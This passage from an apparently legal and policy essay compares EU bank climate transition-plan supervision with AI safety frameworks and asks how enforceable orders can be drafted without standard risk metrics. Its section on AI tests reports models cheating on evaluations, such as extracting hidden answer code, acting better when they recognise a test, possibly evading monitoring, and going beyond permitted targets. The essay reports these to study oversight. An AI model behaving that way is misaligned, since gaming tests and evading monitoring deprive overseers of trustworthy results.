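The plan should also be consistent with the bank's capital planning and its risk appetite (the amount of risk the board is willing to take), according to *Sustainability risks in banking supervision* (2026), an article by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. Article 74 of the directive extends this to pay, so a bonus for every new cement loan would conflict with a plan to reduce cement lending.

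### How supervisors review a plan

Supervisors assess the plan as part of the supervisory review and evaluation process, their yearly examination of each bank. They look at the bank's business model, its governance, and the risks to its capital and access to cash. They then score the bank, tell it what to correct and decide how much capital it needs.

As part of this review, Article 87a requires supervisors to judge the "robustness" of the plan, taking into account the bank's lending policies, its sustainability-related products, and its targets and limits. A well-written plan can therefore fail because loan officers ignore it. If the bank in the example granted a cement maker a ten-year loan last month without asking for an investment plan, that loan file is better evidence of the plan's robustness than anything in the plan itself.

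The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, says supervisors need to understand the assumptions behind a bank's targets and the scenarios it chose. The cement target shows why. Suppose the price of carbon emissions rises by €60 a tonne in the bank's adverse scenario. That would add €42 to the cost of a tonne of cement if producing it emits 700 kg. Even if the clients reach the target of 560 kg, it would add €33.60, which is more than the €30 the bank's credit analysts estimate most of them could absorb before they had trouble repaying their loans.

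The bank could therefore hit its target and still suffer the losses the plan was meant to prevent. To bring the extra cost down to €30, the clients would need to reach 500 kg. A supervisor can find this gap using the bank's own figures, without judging how much carbon dioxide a cement maker ought to emit.

Supervisors have less guidance on how to score what they find. The Bundesbank noted in April 2026 that the EBA was still revising its guidelines for the yearly review, so the first plans were due before supervisors had a final common method for judging them.

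### Ordering a bank to strengthen its plan

CRD VI lets supervisors require banks to reduce the impact of ESG factors, according to GRIP's *How CRD VI wants credit institutions to manage ESG risks*. Under Article 104, which lists supervisory measures, a supervisor can make a bank reduce ESG risks by adjusting its business strategy, governance and risk management, and to that end can ask it to reinforce the targets, measures and actions in its transition plan.

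This wording ties the stronger target to a reduction in risk. In the example, the supervisor could use the bank's own scenario to justify a target of 500 kg, but couldn't justify 450 kg merely because a scientific pathway to climate neutrality requires it.

Even 500 kg might be hard to defend if the bank offered to reduce the risk another way, such as by lending less to cement makers, demanding more collateral or letting the longest loans run out before carbon prices rise. EU authorities must choose the least burdensome measure that works, so the supervisor would have to explain why these alternatives were not enough. A better order might require the bank to bring its expected loss in the adverse scenario below a limit set by its own board, and let the bank choose how.

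Bank supervisors are still better placed to require changes than the European Commission is under Article 93 of the AI Act. They can act on the yearly review without a separate evaluation, and the law expressly lets them require changes to the plan.

Article 67 of the directive lists breaches that every member state must be able to punish, but a weak transition plan isn't one of them. A supervisor can still penalise a weak plan by treating it as part of the bank's governance arrangements, which are on the list, or by issuing a decision and punishing the bank if it repeatedly fails to comply. The maximum fines and daily penalties are much the same as those the ECB can impose under its own powers, but the ECB can use those powers without a repeated failure. In the most serious cases the supervisor can also withdraw the bank's licence.

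### Bank safety or climate goals

A plan that protects the bank may not help the climate. If the bank in the example sold all its cement loans to an investment fund, it would no longer lose money when carbon prices rose, but the kilns would emit as much as before. A plan might also do a great deal for the climate but put the bank at risk, such as by making a large loan to a start-up with an untested method of making clean cement. If the method failed, the loan could badly damage the bank.

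Supervisors and lawyers disagree about how far the directive lets officials look beyond the bank's own losses. The Bundesbank takes the narrow view. It writes that supervisors assess the risks that climate change and the transition create for a bank, not whether its business model is compatible with a transition to climate neutrality. The ECB's Frank Elderson made a related point when he told members of the European Parliament, "We are a body that applies the rules, not adopts them", according to Agence Europe's *European banks must strengthen resilience against geopolitical risks says Frank Elderson*. He also compared the ECB's climate work with its analysis of the risks from US tariffs.

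This view reflects a concern about who should make climate policy. Parliaments can raise the carbon price or ban a fuel because voters can remove them, but nobody elects bank supervisors, whose independence is easier to defend if they stick to keeping banks sound. A supervisor that pushed banks to stop lending to a legal industry would be making climate policy without a mandate.

Supporters of a broader role can point to Article 76, which explicitly mentions climate neutrality and the scientific advisory board. Freshfields' *Managing ESG risks in an evolving regulatory landscape* goes further and says that the plans "must align with EU climate objectives". Supporters can also argue on economic grounds that if every bank sells its riskiest loans, each looks safer, but the emissions continue and the whole financial system faces more floods and droughts later. A supervisor that looks only at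 one bank at a time will miss this risk.

The narrow view has the stronger legal basis. The Commission's 2021 proposal referred to risks from a bank's "misalignment" with EU policy objectives. Legislators replaced this with risks from the process of adjustment, which is something that happens to the bank rather than a standard it has to meet. The EBA also reads the directive differently from Freshfields. Its guidelines don't require a bank to aim for full alignment with the EU's climate objectives or to follow a particular path.

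EU legislators also addressed climate goals in a separate law, the 2024 corporate due diligence directive, which would have required large companies, including banks, to adopt plans compatible with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. In 2025 governments disagreed about whether to keep this requirement. A compromise text from the Council of the European Union would have kept a duty to adopt a plan and let authorities advise on its design, but the final reform deleted the duty. A supervisor who tried to reimpose it through Article 76 would have trouble defending that in court.

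In practice, the two views often lead to the same question. In January 2024 the ECB compared the lending of 95 banks with the EU's climate objectives and found about 90% of the banks misaligned. It treated this as a sign of risk, because a bank whose clients are far behind a policy will lose money if governments enforce it. If the EU instead weakened its carbon price, the cement makers in the example would face lower costs, and the supervisor would lose much of its argument for a target of 500 kg. Under a duty to meet climate goals, the target would not change.

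### Reviews and orders by late 2026

The first full year of the new rules produced little public evidence about how supervisors use them. ECB Banking Supervision calls climate and nature-related risks a key priority "as banks develop credible transition plans", which suggests that it considers many of the plans unfinished. It also reviews its priorities every year in light of the banks' results (*Supervisory priorities 2026-28*, 2025), so a poor first set of plans could lead to closer scrutiny in 2027.

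Outsiders can't tell how many plans the ECB has examined in detail or whether it has made any bank change its targets. The ECB publishes banks' individual capital requirements but normally keeps its other measures confidential. The public learned what the ECB had told ABANCA and Crédit Agricole to do only because the banks missed their deadlines. An order to strengthen a transition plan could also stay secret if the bank obeyed it.

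The published findings are about risk management in general and don't show that a bank's targets would protect it. The Bundesbank reports that all the banks it surveyed now take account of how ESG factors affect their risks, and that their methods are becoming more sophisticated but their data still has gaps.

Supervisors have deliberately held back on enforcing a related disclosure duty. Since 2025 every EU bank has had to publish information about its ESG risks, but the simpler forms for smaller banks weren't ready, so the smallest banks would have had to fill in forms written for the largest. The EBA therefore recommended that supervisors temporarily make enforcement against newly covered banks a low priority, and Germany's financial supervisor agreed.

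### Less data from borrowers

A bank needs information from its clients to set a target and measure progress. Until recently, EU law was going to require many of those clients to publish it. The Omnibus I reform, in force since 18 March 2026, raised the reporting thresholds from 250 to 1,000 employees and from €50 million to €450 million in turnover. The Bundesbank estimates that this reduces the number of companies that have to report by more than 80%.

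A cement maker with 600 employees no longer has to publish its emissions under these rules. The reform also limits the information that larger companies can request from smaller ones for their own sustainability reports. Banks may still request more for risk management, so they can get the emissions figures directly from the cement maker. But each bank may word its questions differently, and the same company may give two banks figures that don't match.

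The ECB broadly welcomed simpler reporting but warned against cutting too much, since both it and the banks need the data. The Bundesbank worries that banks' risk management could suffer if borrowers don't supply the information.

The reform doesn't change a bank's duty under Article 76. A bank that says it has no emissions data for a third of its cement clients will still have to explain how it tried to get the data and how it estimated the missing figures. But supervisors may have to accept more estimates, and a bank can dispute an order more easily if both sides are relying on estimates.

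### The Bank of England and the US agencies

The Bank of England supervises British banks through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). In December 2025 the PRA replaced its 2019 climate expectations with a more detailed statement and gave banks and insurers six months to find out where they fell short and plan how to catch up. The statement covers governance, risk management, scenario analysis and data, much like the EU's rules, but it doesn't require a transition plan. The British government consulted in 2025 on whether large companies should have to publish one.

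A British supervisor therefore has no express power over targets in a plan. It can use its general powers to order an outside expert's report on a bank, impose a requirement or ask for more capital. To do so, it has to find a weakness in how the bank manages its risks, and the bank's plan, if there is one, is part of the evidence. The ECB was in a similar position before 2026.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators issued joint climate principles in October 2023 for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. One of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, withdrew from the principles in March 2025, and all three agencies rescinded the principles that October. They said separate principles were unnecessary because their existing standards already required banks to manage all material risks.

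In principle, a US examiner can still criticise a bank that ignores flood risk to the houses securing its mortgages. But the examiner no longer has published guidance on good climate risk management, and would have to derive a standard from the bank's general duty to operate safely. The agencies' leaders have also made clear that climate isn't a priority, which matters at least as much to an examiner deciding what to raise.

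The American principles lasted two years because the agencies that issued them could withdraw them. European supervisors face similar political pressure. The Bundesbank says resistance to climate policy led the Basel Committee, which sets global banking standards, to close its climate task force and the Financial Stability Board to end its climate work. The ECB can also soften its guides, but only legislators can remove Article 76. Similarly, the duty in the AI Act is harder to undo than the Code of Practice that explains it.

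### Transition plans and safety frameworks side by side

The table compares a transition plan under CRD VI with a safety framework under the AI laws in the EU, California and New York.

| | Transition plan | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The bank | The frontier developer |
| Main danger | Losses that weaken the bank | Severe harm to the public |
| Duty to have one | Article 76 of the directive | State law in California and, from 2027, New York; in the EU, the Code for those who sign it |
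| Period covered | At least ten years | Current models and the next capability thresholds |
| Figures | The bank sets quantifiable targets | The developer sets capability thresholds |
| Publication | Not required by the directive | Required in California and New York; Code signatories send the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| Official review | Part of the yearly supervisory review | No fixed cycle |
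| Power to have the document strengthened | Express, in Article 104 | None express |
| Daily penalties | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | No express power for models |

AI supervisors have one advantage over bank supervisors. A bank supervisor who wants a stronger target has to show that the bank itself could lose money. Article 55 of the AI Act is about systemic risk, so the AI Office can object to a cyber threshold of 60% because attackers could use the model against hospitals, even if the developer would lose no money.

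In most other respects, bank supervisors have the advantage over the AI Office. For one, they can require a bank to hold more capital when they doubt its risk management. For a bank with €100 billion in risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for how risky they are), an extra 0.1 percentage points means €100 million more capital. The bank bears the cost every year until the supervisor is satisfied, so it has a reason to fix a weak plan before anyone orders it to. AI developers have no capital requirement that the AI Office could raise.

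Banks also need a licence. Supervisors hardly ever withdraw one over a document, but a bank needs their approval to buy a competitor or appoint a new chief executive, so it has good reason to stay on reasonable terms with them. By contrast, a developer does not need approval under the EU AI Act to train its next model.

The ECB has supervised the largest banks since 2014 through teams assigned to each, and national supervisors had known many of the banks for decades before that. When a bank commits in its transition plan to cut lending to cement makers, these officials can check the commitment against years of loan data and against whether the bank kept similar commitments in the past. The AI Office is still building this kind of knowledge about AI developers.

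The difference in speed may be the hardest to overcome. Banks finance assets such as cement kilns that last for decades, so a bank that sets a weak target in 2026 can still correct it after the next yearly review. A frontier developer can release several models in a year, and a threshold that looked cautious in January may be irrelevant by autumn. An AI supervisor that reviewed frameworks yearly would often be reviewing rules for models the company had already replaced. It would need to review the framework whenever the developer's tests showed a large jump in ability, including for a model used only inside the company.

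## Whether orders can be enforced without standard risk metrics

A company that has to reduce a risk can object that nobody agrees on how to measure it. That objection would fail against many financial rules. EU law requires a bank to hold core capital of at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, so a bank with 4.2% is in breach, and a judge doesn't have to decide how much capital is enough.

That ratio is close to a standard risk metric, a measure that every company calculates the same way so that officials can compare the results and set a limit. Officials have no comparable metric for the danger of an AI model or for a bank's exposure to climate change.

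### The case for needing a common measure

Suppose the European Commission requires the developer in the earlier example to keep the risk of cyberattacks "acceptable". Officials think a model that takes over a simulated network in 26% of attempts is too dangerous. The company's expert replies that real attacks would mostly fail. Without an agreed measure of risk, a judge has no good way to choose between the two opinions.

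The company can also complain of unequal treatment. A competitor's model may have scored only 12%, but on a network with newer software and one hour per attempt instead of three. If officials act only against the first company, its model may be the less dangerous one.

Proportionality is a further difficulty. An EU authority must choose the mildest measure that works and be able to show that the burden it imposes isn't excessive. The company can estimate that burden in money, for instance €150 million in lost sales from a three-month delay, but officials have no comparable figure for the attacks they expect to prevent.

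Officials who can't measure a risk can't say how much of it they will allow. The company then doesn't know when it has done enough to comply with an order, which is particularly unfair if a penalty grows every day until it complies.

All of this is a strong argument against ordering a company to have an acceptable level of risk, but supervisors can order other things, most of which are easier to measure.

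### Four kinds of order

| Order | What officials must measure | Bank example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce or complete an analysis | Delivery date, contents and quality of the reasoning | Find out which farm loans depend on scarce water | Justify a 60% cyber threshold with test results |
| Follow the company's own rule | Whatever the rule refers to | Grant no ten-year cement loan without the client's investment plan | Release no model whose filters block under 95% of test requests |
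| Adopt a named safeguard | Whether it is in place and working | Require insurance for mortgaged houses in flood zones | Cut test agents off from the internet |
| Bring risk below a level | The risk itself, or a substitute for it | Keep losses on cement loans below €100 million in an adverse scenario | Keep expected damage from misuse below a fixed sum |

An order to complete an analysis makes sense when nobody knows how large the risk is. Both of the ECB's climate penalties enforced such orders. If the analysis isn't good enough, officials can point to a particular gap. For example, a judge doesn't need to know how likely a drought is to check whether a bank left out the subsidiary that made all its farm loans. The weakness is that a company can do the analysis properly, conclude that the risk is small, and change nothing.

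When officials enforce a company's own rule, the company has already chosen the measure. If the rule requires a developer's filters to block 380 of 400 test requests and they blocked 352, officials need only the test records to show a violation, even if another developer uses different requests. The complaint about equal treatment is stronger here, because a company with a threshold of 20% can face a penalty for a release that a competitor with a threshold of 60% could make freely. Published grades of frameworks can't correct for this because they rate the documents, not the danger of the models.

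A named safeguard may be a piece of equipment, a procedure or a ban. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) praised OpenAI for not training the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. An authority with the necessary powers could ban such training and check the training records without estimating how likely the model is to deceive anyone.

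The regulator would still have to explain why the ban is worthwhile. A safeguard can also be in place but not work. METR warned that if future models show fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may only have become better at evading the company's monitoring. It said outsiders would need deep access to internal systems to tell whether this had happened.

A simple safeguard can depend on an earlier measurement of risk, as flood insurance in the United States shows. Banks there must require insurance on mortgaged buildings in mapped high-risk flood zones, and regulators fine banks that don't. An examiner only has to look for a policy in the loan file, because the government has already mapped the areas with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year.

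The objection about metrics applies best to an order to bring risk below a set level. Even then, officials can choose a substitute measure and define it in the order. For example, they could require the filters to block at least 380 of 400 new requests written by an outside tester. A judge can tell whether the company passed, but neither the judge nor the officials can know how much danger remains when the filters block 95%, so officials need to justify the choice of 380 separately.

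To prove a breach, officials need a measure that the order defines well enough for a judge to apply. They need a common measure only if they want to compare companies or set the same limit for all of them.

### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

The leading American case on vague orders, the Eleventh Circuit's *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), concerned a small medical laboratory. LabMD's billing manager had the file-sharing program LimeWire on her computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with personal information on 9,300 people, including their dates of birth, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes.

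The FTC brought a case against LabMD in 2013 over a security lapse. An FTC administrative law judge dismissed it because he saw no proof that the lapse had caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury. The commissioners overruled him and ordered LabMD to run a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with an employee in charge, a risk assessment, safeguards, regular testing and an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. Apart from the subject, much of that list resembles what an AI company's safety framework covers.

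The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice, but threw out the order because the court could not see how a judge would enforce it.

The judges imagined a later hearing at which the FTC complains that LabMD's programme lacks a measure, "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert disagrees. The court cannot tell from the order which expert is right. The FTC needs "clear and convincing" proof to have LabMD held in contempt, so it loses. If the court ordered LabMD to adopt x anyway, the FTC could return to ask for y and then z, and the court would end up managing the company.

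An order to "maintain reasonable safeguards against cyber misuse" would have the same fault. But the judges did not ask for a measure of risk. They wrote that if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, "a narrowly drawn and easily enforceable order might have followed", requiring LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs. A court could enforce such an order without knowing the probability of a data leak.

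The FTC changed its data security orders after the LabMD ruling. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, announced that new orders would require specific safeguards matched to the allegations in each complaint, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC announces improvements to FTC orders in data security cases* (2020). The FTC would also approve the outside assessors, reconsider that approval every two years, and receive the documents behind their conclusions. The announcement, reposted as *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020), lists yearly staff training, access controls, patch management and encryption as examples of the safeguards. *New and improved*, an article from the University of North Carolina's law journals, points out that the FTC openly had the ruling in mind.

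These newer orders still contain the general duty to run a comprehensive security programme. A court that followed LabMD could refuse to enforce that general duty but still enforce the duty to encrypt.

The LabMD ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a California developer with customers in Florida could take its case to the Eleventh Circuit. The California judge hearing the state's suit against OpenAI doesn't have to follow LabMD, though California courts also expect an injunction to be clear enough to obey.

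The ECB's climate orders might not have survived in that court. The ECB required Crédit Agricole to "reinforce its identification" of its material climate risks, which seems close to an order to be reasonable, though the full, unpublished decision may have been far more specific. The ECB also has an easier task than the FTC, because it decides for itself whether a bank has complied. EU judges then check whether the ECB's facts are accurate and complete and whether they support its conclusion. The same wording might therefore hold up in the EU courts but not in the Atlanta court.

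### What EU courts want explained

In the EU, an authority is more likely to lose in court because it gave poor reasons. *The General Court delivers its first four judgments* (General Court of the European Union, 2020) summarises the court's first four decisions on penalties that the ECB had imposed on banks, all issued on 8 July 2020.

Three of the cases concerned Crédit Agricole and two of its subsidiaries. They had counted certain instruments as core capital without first getting permission, and the ECB had imposed penalties of €4.3 million, €300,000 and €200,000. The court agreed that the companies had broken the rule and had been negligent, but it annulled all three penalties.

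The ECB cited the seriousness and duration of the breach and mitigating circumstances, but did not explain how it used them to set the amount. It also left out the bank's size, which by its own account was particularly relevant. The court therefore could not check whether the penalties were effective, proportionate and dissuasive. It held that the duty to give reasons matters even more when an authority has wide discretion, and the ECB could have imposed penalties of up to 10% of the group's annual turnover.

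In the fourth case, the court upheld a €1.6 million penalty on a bank it called VQ, which had bought back its own shares without permission. The penalty was 0.03% of the bank's turnover. The court found it proportionate because there was no reasonable doubt about what the rule meant.

Judging by the three annulments, a standard metric would not be enough to make orders enforceable. Core capital is among the most standardised measures in banking, and the ECB could calculate to the euro how much of it the companies had misclassified, but it still lost because it hadn't shown its reasoning.

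The ECB later corrected the decision, relying mostly on qualitative reasoning. The ECB's *Imposition of an administrative penalty on Crédit Agricole S.A* (2022) records that the Court of Justice dismissed the bank's appeal in June 2021 and that the ECB imposed almost the same penalty, €4,275,000, in July 2022. The ECB rated the bank's misconduct "high" because the bank had carried on despite an explicit warning. It rated the impact "low", based on how long the breach lasted, how much capital was involved and how much that had changed the bank's capital ratio. It combined these ratings to class the breach as "moderately severe", then took into account the bank's size and the fact that the ECB had eventually granted permission.

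The AI Office could grade an infringement in a similar way. It could rate misconduct by whether the company had ignored warnings or hidden results. Impact would be harder to rate because AI has no equivalent of the capital ratio. Officials could at least consider how many people had access to the model, for how many days, and what share of harmful requests got past the filters.

A precise number doesn't help if nobody can tell how it was calculated. When the Commission fined banks for rigging a market in interest-rate derivatives, it used a reduction factor of 98.849% without properly explaining how it had arrived at that figure. Agence Europe's *EU General Court dismisses most of appeals* reported that the General Court annulled the amount of JPMorgan's fine but, after doing its own calculation, set it at the same €337,196,000. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Crédit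 Agricole's fine had the same defect, and the General Court reduced it to €110 million.

Poor reasons may delay a fine under the AI Act without defeating it, but they could defeat a measure under Article 93, because judges can't rewrite such a measure.

Courts also expect an authority to examine each company's situation. The ECB lost a 2020 case about payment commitments, which are banks' promises to pay into deposit guarantee and bank rescue funds, because it hadn't done this. It then reissued orders that made banks deduct the full amount of the collateral behind these commitments. The ECB reasoned that a bank still counted the collateral as an asset but couldn't use it to absorb losses.

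The banks appealed again. According to a notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, one argued that nobody had genuinely analysed its individual situation. The Court of Justice rejected a group of these appeals in December 2025 and found that the ECB had given enough reasons, according to MLex's *EU banks lose appeals over ECB’s irrevocable payment-commitment orders* (2025). It rejected two German banks' appeals in its *Case C‑556/24 P* (2026) and found the measure proportionate, according to MLex's *Deutsche Bank, Bausparkasse lose EU appeal over ECB treatment of payment commitments* (2026). The ECB had demanded a deduction of exactly 100% and defended that figure with an argument about each bank's accounts, without an industry-wide estimate of how likely banks were to lose the money.

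### Equal treatment without equal numbers

A company rarely escapes an order by showing that its competitors behave just as badly. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), the US Supreme Court let the FTC enforce an order against one company before dealing with competitors that allegedly did the same thing. The court left that choice to the FTC unless the agency had clearly abused its discretion. Under EU law, too, a company can't rely on someone else's unpunished breach.

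EU authorities must still treat comparable cases alike unless they have a good reason not to. This will be hard for officials who rely on each company's own tests, for the reasons the developer with the 26% score would give. But they don't have to wait for the industry to agree on a standard. The AI Office could test the models of all ten or so companies that received its safety questions, using the same 200 attempts on the same simulated network. The results might be a poor guide to real attacks, but they would be a fair basis for deciding which company to look at first.

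(It would need legal grounds for evaluating each model, as well as the staff and computing time, so a comparison of three or four models is more realistic.)

### How far AI tests are from a standard

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on a scoring rule. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

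METR could count these attempts as failures, count them as successes or leave them out.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

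If an order required extra monitoring of any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, it would have to specify whether cheating counts as success. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the limit by METR's usual method, but far above it if cheating counted. The usual method suits a company that wants to know whether the model can do the work without cheating. A supervisor worried about dangerous abilities has more reason to count cheating as success, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown a skill, even if it isn't the one the test was meant to measure.

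METR still judged that the model did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. An official could reason the same way and may well be right, but a company could challenge that conclusion more easily than a measurement.

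The evaluation would have another weakness as evidence in court, because OpenAI had to review and approve the post. METR understood that this review was only about confidential information and says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an unusually clear example from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which the model must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. It scored 99.9% in a second harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

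The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, well above its best result in the first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar finding for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of one game when it could retain its reasoning and condense the conversation. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

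Even people who follow the subject closely mix up such results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that many outlets had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same comparison itself.

Officials would face the same choice of harness in a cyber test, although ARC-AGI-3 itself doesn't test for dangerous abilities. A plain, shared harness is best for comparing companies. To find out what a determined attacker could do, officials should use the best harness available, which may differ from model to model. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both results because it thinks they answer different questions. A supervisor could do the same, as long as each order states which result counts.

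Some measures exist only because a company built them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a new test, prompted by the attack on Hugging Face, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra in 0%. This is a large improvement on an important question for supervisors, but the company that trained the model also wrote the test. The meaning of 0% also depends on the number of attempts. If a model stays within bounds in all 50 attempts, its true failure rate could still be around 6%, compared with about 1% if it does so in all 300.

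### Attempts to calculate the danger

Researchers have tried to translate test results into expected harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a danger down into factors such as the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do, then estimates how much an AI model changes each one. The paper concludes that these changes cannot be calculated directly from a model's capabilities because the links are too complex, so it relies on expert judgment, as the nuclear industry does.

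The experts study and discuss the evidence, then each gives a best guess and a confidence interval for every factor. The researchers combine the answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to cyberattacks. It starts with the harm attackers do without AI, adds the effect of the AI model, and links the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that depend on each other. It also compares estimates from language models with those of human experts.

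A simplified calculation shows how sensitive such a result can be. Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year without AI, succeed 5% of the time and cause €2 million of damage per success:

50 × 10 × 0.05 × €2 million = €50 million a year

One expert thinks that with the new model each group would attempt 12 attacks and succeed 8% of the time, which gives €96 million, an increase of €46 million. Another agrees on everything except the success rate, which he puts at 6%. That gives €72 million, an increase of €22 million. If an order limited the increase to €30 million, the first expert would find the company in breach and the second would find it in compliance. The judge would face the same problem as in the hearing that the Eleventh Circuit imagined.

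*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from expert judgement and update it with each new test result. It also warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, much-discussed failure. For that reason, an estimate of cyber risk made in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack might need review.

These models seem more useful for deciding what to order than for proving a breach. The two experts in the example disagree only about the success rate, so both would probably support a safeguard that reduces it. The US nuclear regulator uses its numbers in much the same way. Its benchmark of less than one serious accident to a reactor core in 10,000 years of operation helps officials decide which improvements are worth demanding. Inspectors then enforce particular requirements, such as working backup generators.

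A common standard for AI risk may be slow to come. Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology moves so fast. She adds that better science alone won't settle what counts as harmful or as a good evaluation, because these are partly questions of value. That seems right about how much danger to accept, but less so about how to run a test, since two laboratories can use the same time limit without changing their values. The guidance on outside evaluations that the Commission sent to companies in August 2026 is a start on the more modest task of standardizing tests.

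### Climate metrics disagree too

Banks have had longer to work on climate risk and can buy measures of it, but those measures often conflict. In 2021 Julia Bingler, Chiara Colesanti Senni and Pierre Monnin compared 69 metrics of transition risk from nine providers for about 1,500 large listed companies. Agreement was higher for the companies most exposed to the risk and among metrics based on similar scenarios.

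This pattern makes some orders easier to enforce than others. A supervisor can order a bank to examine its most exposed clients and expect different providers' metrics to identify many of the same ones. But if the order requires the bank to keep its overall risk below a certain score, the result will depend on which provider the bank uses.

Alignment metrics, which compare a bank's lending with a path to a climate goal, vary for similar reasons. A bank might have lent €4 billion to a cement maker that emits 750 kg of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement, and €1 billion to one that emits 400 kg. Weighted by loan size, its clients emit an average of 680 kg per tonne. If both produce the same amount of cement and the bank weights them by output, the average is 575 kg. Against a benchmark of 600 kg, the bank is misaligned by the first method and aligned by the second.

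The ECB avoided part of this problem in its 2024 study of 95 banks by applying the same method to all of them. A bank could still dispute the method, but it could not argue that it had been assessed differently from the others.

Supervisors have also let climate risk affect capital requirements without an agreed metric. In November 2022 the ECB said that its climate exercises that year had raised or lowered the supervisory scores of a small number of banks enough to affect the capital they had to hold. The ECB used climate risk as one element in a broader judgement of each bank. It didn't simply convert a calculated climate loss into a requirement, since the 2022 stress test had no direct effect on capital. The ECB publishes each bank's total requirement but not the part due to climate risk, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it treated banks consistently.

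Hungary's central bank, by contrast, has since 2020 let banks hold less capital against loans for energy-efficient homes, and it uses the building's energy rating to decide which loans qualify. The rating doesn't measure the chance that the borrower will default, but a bank and its supervisor can both read it off a certificate.

Even ordinary credit risk is less standardised than the 4.5% rule suggests. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans with their own models, and found that differences between the models could move a bank's capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%. These differences did not stop supervisors from enforcing capital requirements, and the committee later limited how far banks could lower their requirements by using their own models.

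### When a good score means little

A standard metric would have its own problems. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the standard laboratory test for nitrogen oxide emissions because their software detected the test and reduced emissions during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

AI models might do something similar without anyone programming them to. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and was often aware of its situation. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in deployment, so a low rate of misbehaviour during testing could result either from good training or from the model recognising that it is being tested.

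A bank can improve its score without reducing the risk that the score is supposed to measure. If its €5 billion of cement loans go to clients that emit 700 kg per tonne, it can lower its average to 560 kg, the target in the earlier example, by lending another €5 billion to makers that emit 420 kg. The original clients remain just as exposed to a higher carbon price, and the bank could lose just as much on them.

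A fixed test also encourages the box-ticking that Schuett and colleagues warn about. A developer whose filters must block 95% of a known list of requests will train them on that list. The usual remedy is to keep the test secret or change it often, but a company also needs to know in advance what it has to achieve, as the LabMD judges insisted. Schools do both by publishing the syllabus and the pass mark but keeping the questions secret until the exam. An AI supervisor could announce the kinds of request, the harness, the number of attempts and the required score, then have an outside tester write the requests.

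## Drafting an order that can be enforced

Larkfield is a hypothetical frontier developer with an annual worldwide turnover of €20 billion. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice. In its safety framework, Larkfield promises to give only vetted customers access to any model that can "carry out sophisticated cyberattacks without human help", but the framework contains no test for whether a model can do this. In October 2026 Larkfield released a model called L4. The model report states in one sentence that L4 is below the threshold. Anyone in the EU with a credit card can use L4.

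The AI Office wants Larkfield to write the missing test and apply it. The European Commission would order this by requesting measures under Article 93 of the AI Act.

### The finding and its evidence

A missing test does no harm by itself, so the order has to show what happened because of it. The AI Office first asks for Larkfield's records. They show that L4 took over a simulated company network in 9 of 40 attempts. A manager then wrote that this was "impressive, but not what I'd call sophisticated", but the framework had no rule for checking her judgment.

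The office then evaluates L4 itself. In 300 attempts of up to three hours each, the model succeeds 81 times, or 27%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 32%. The finding can now be short:

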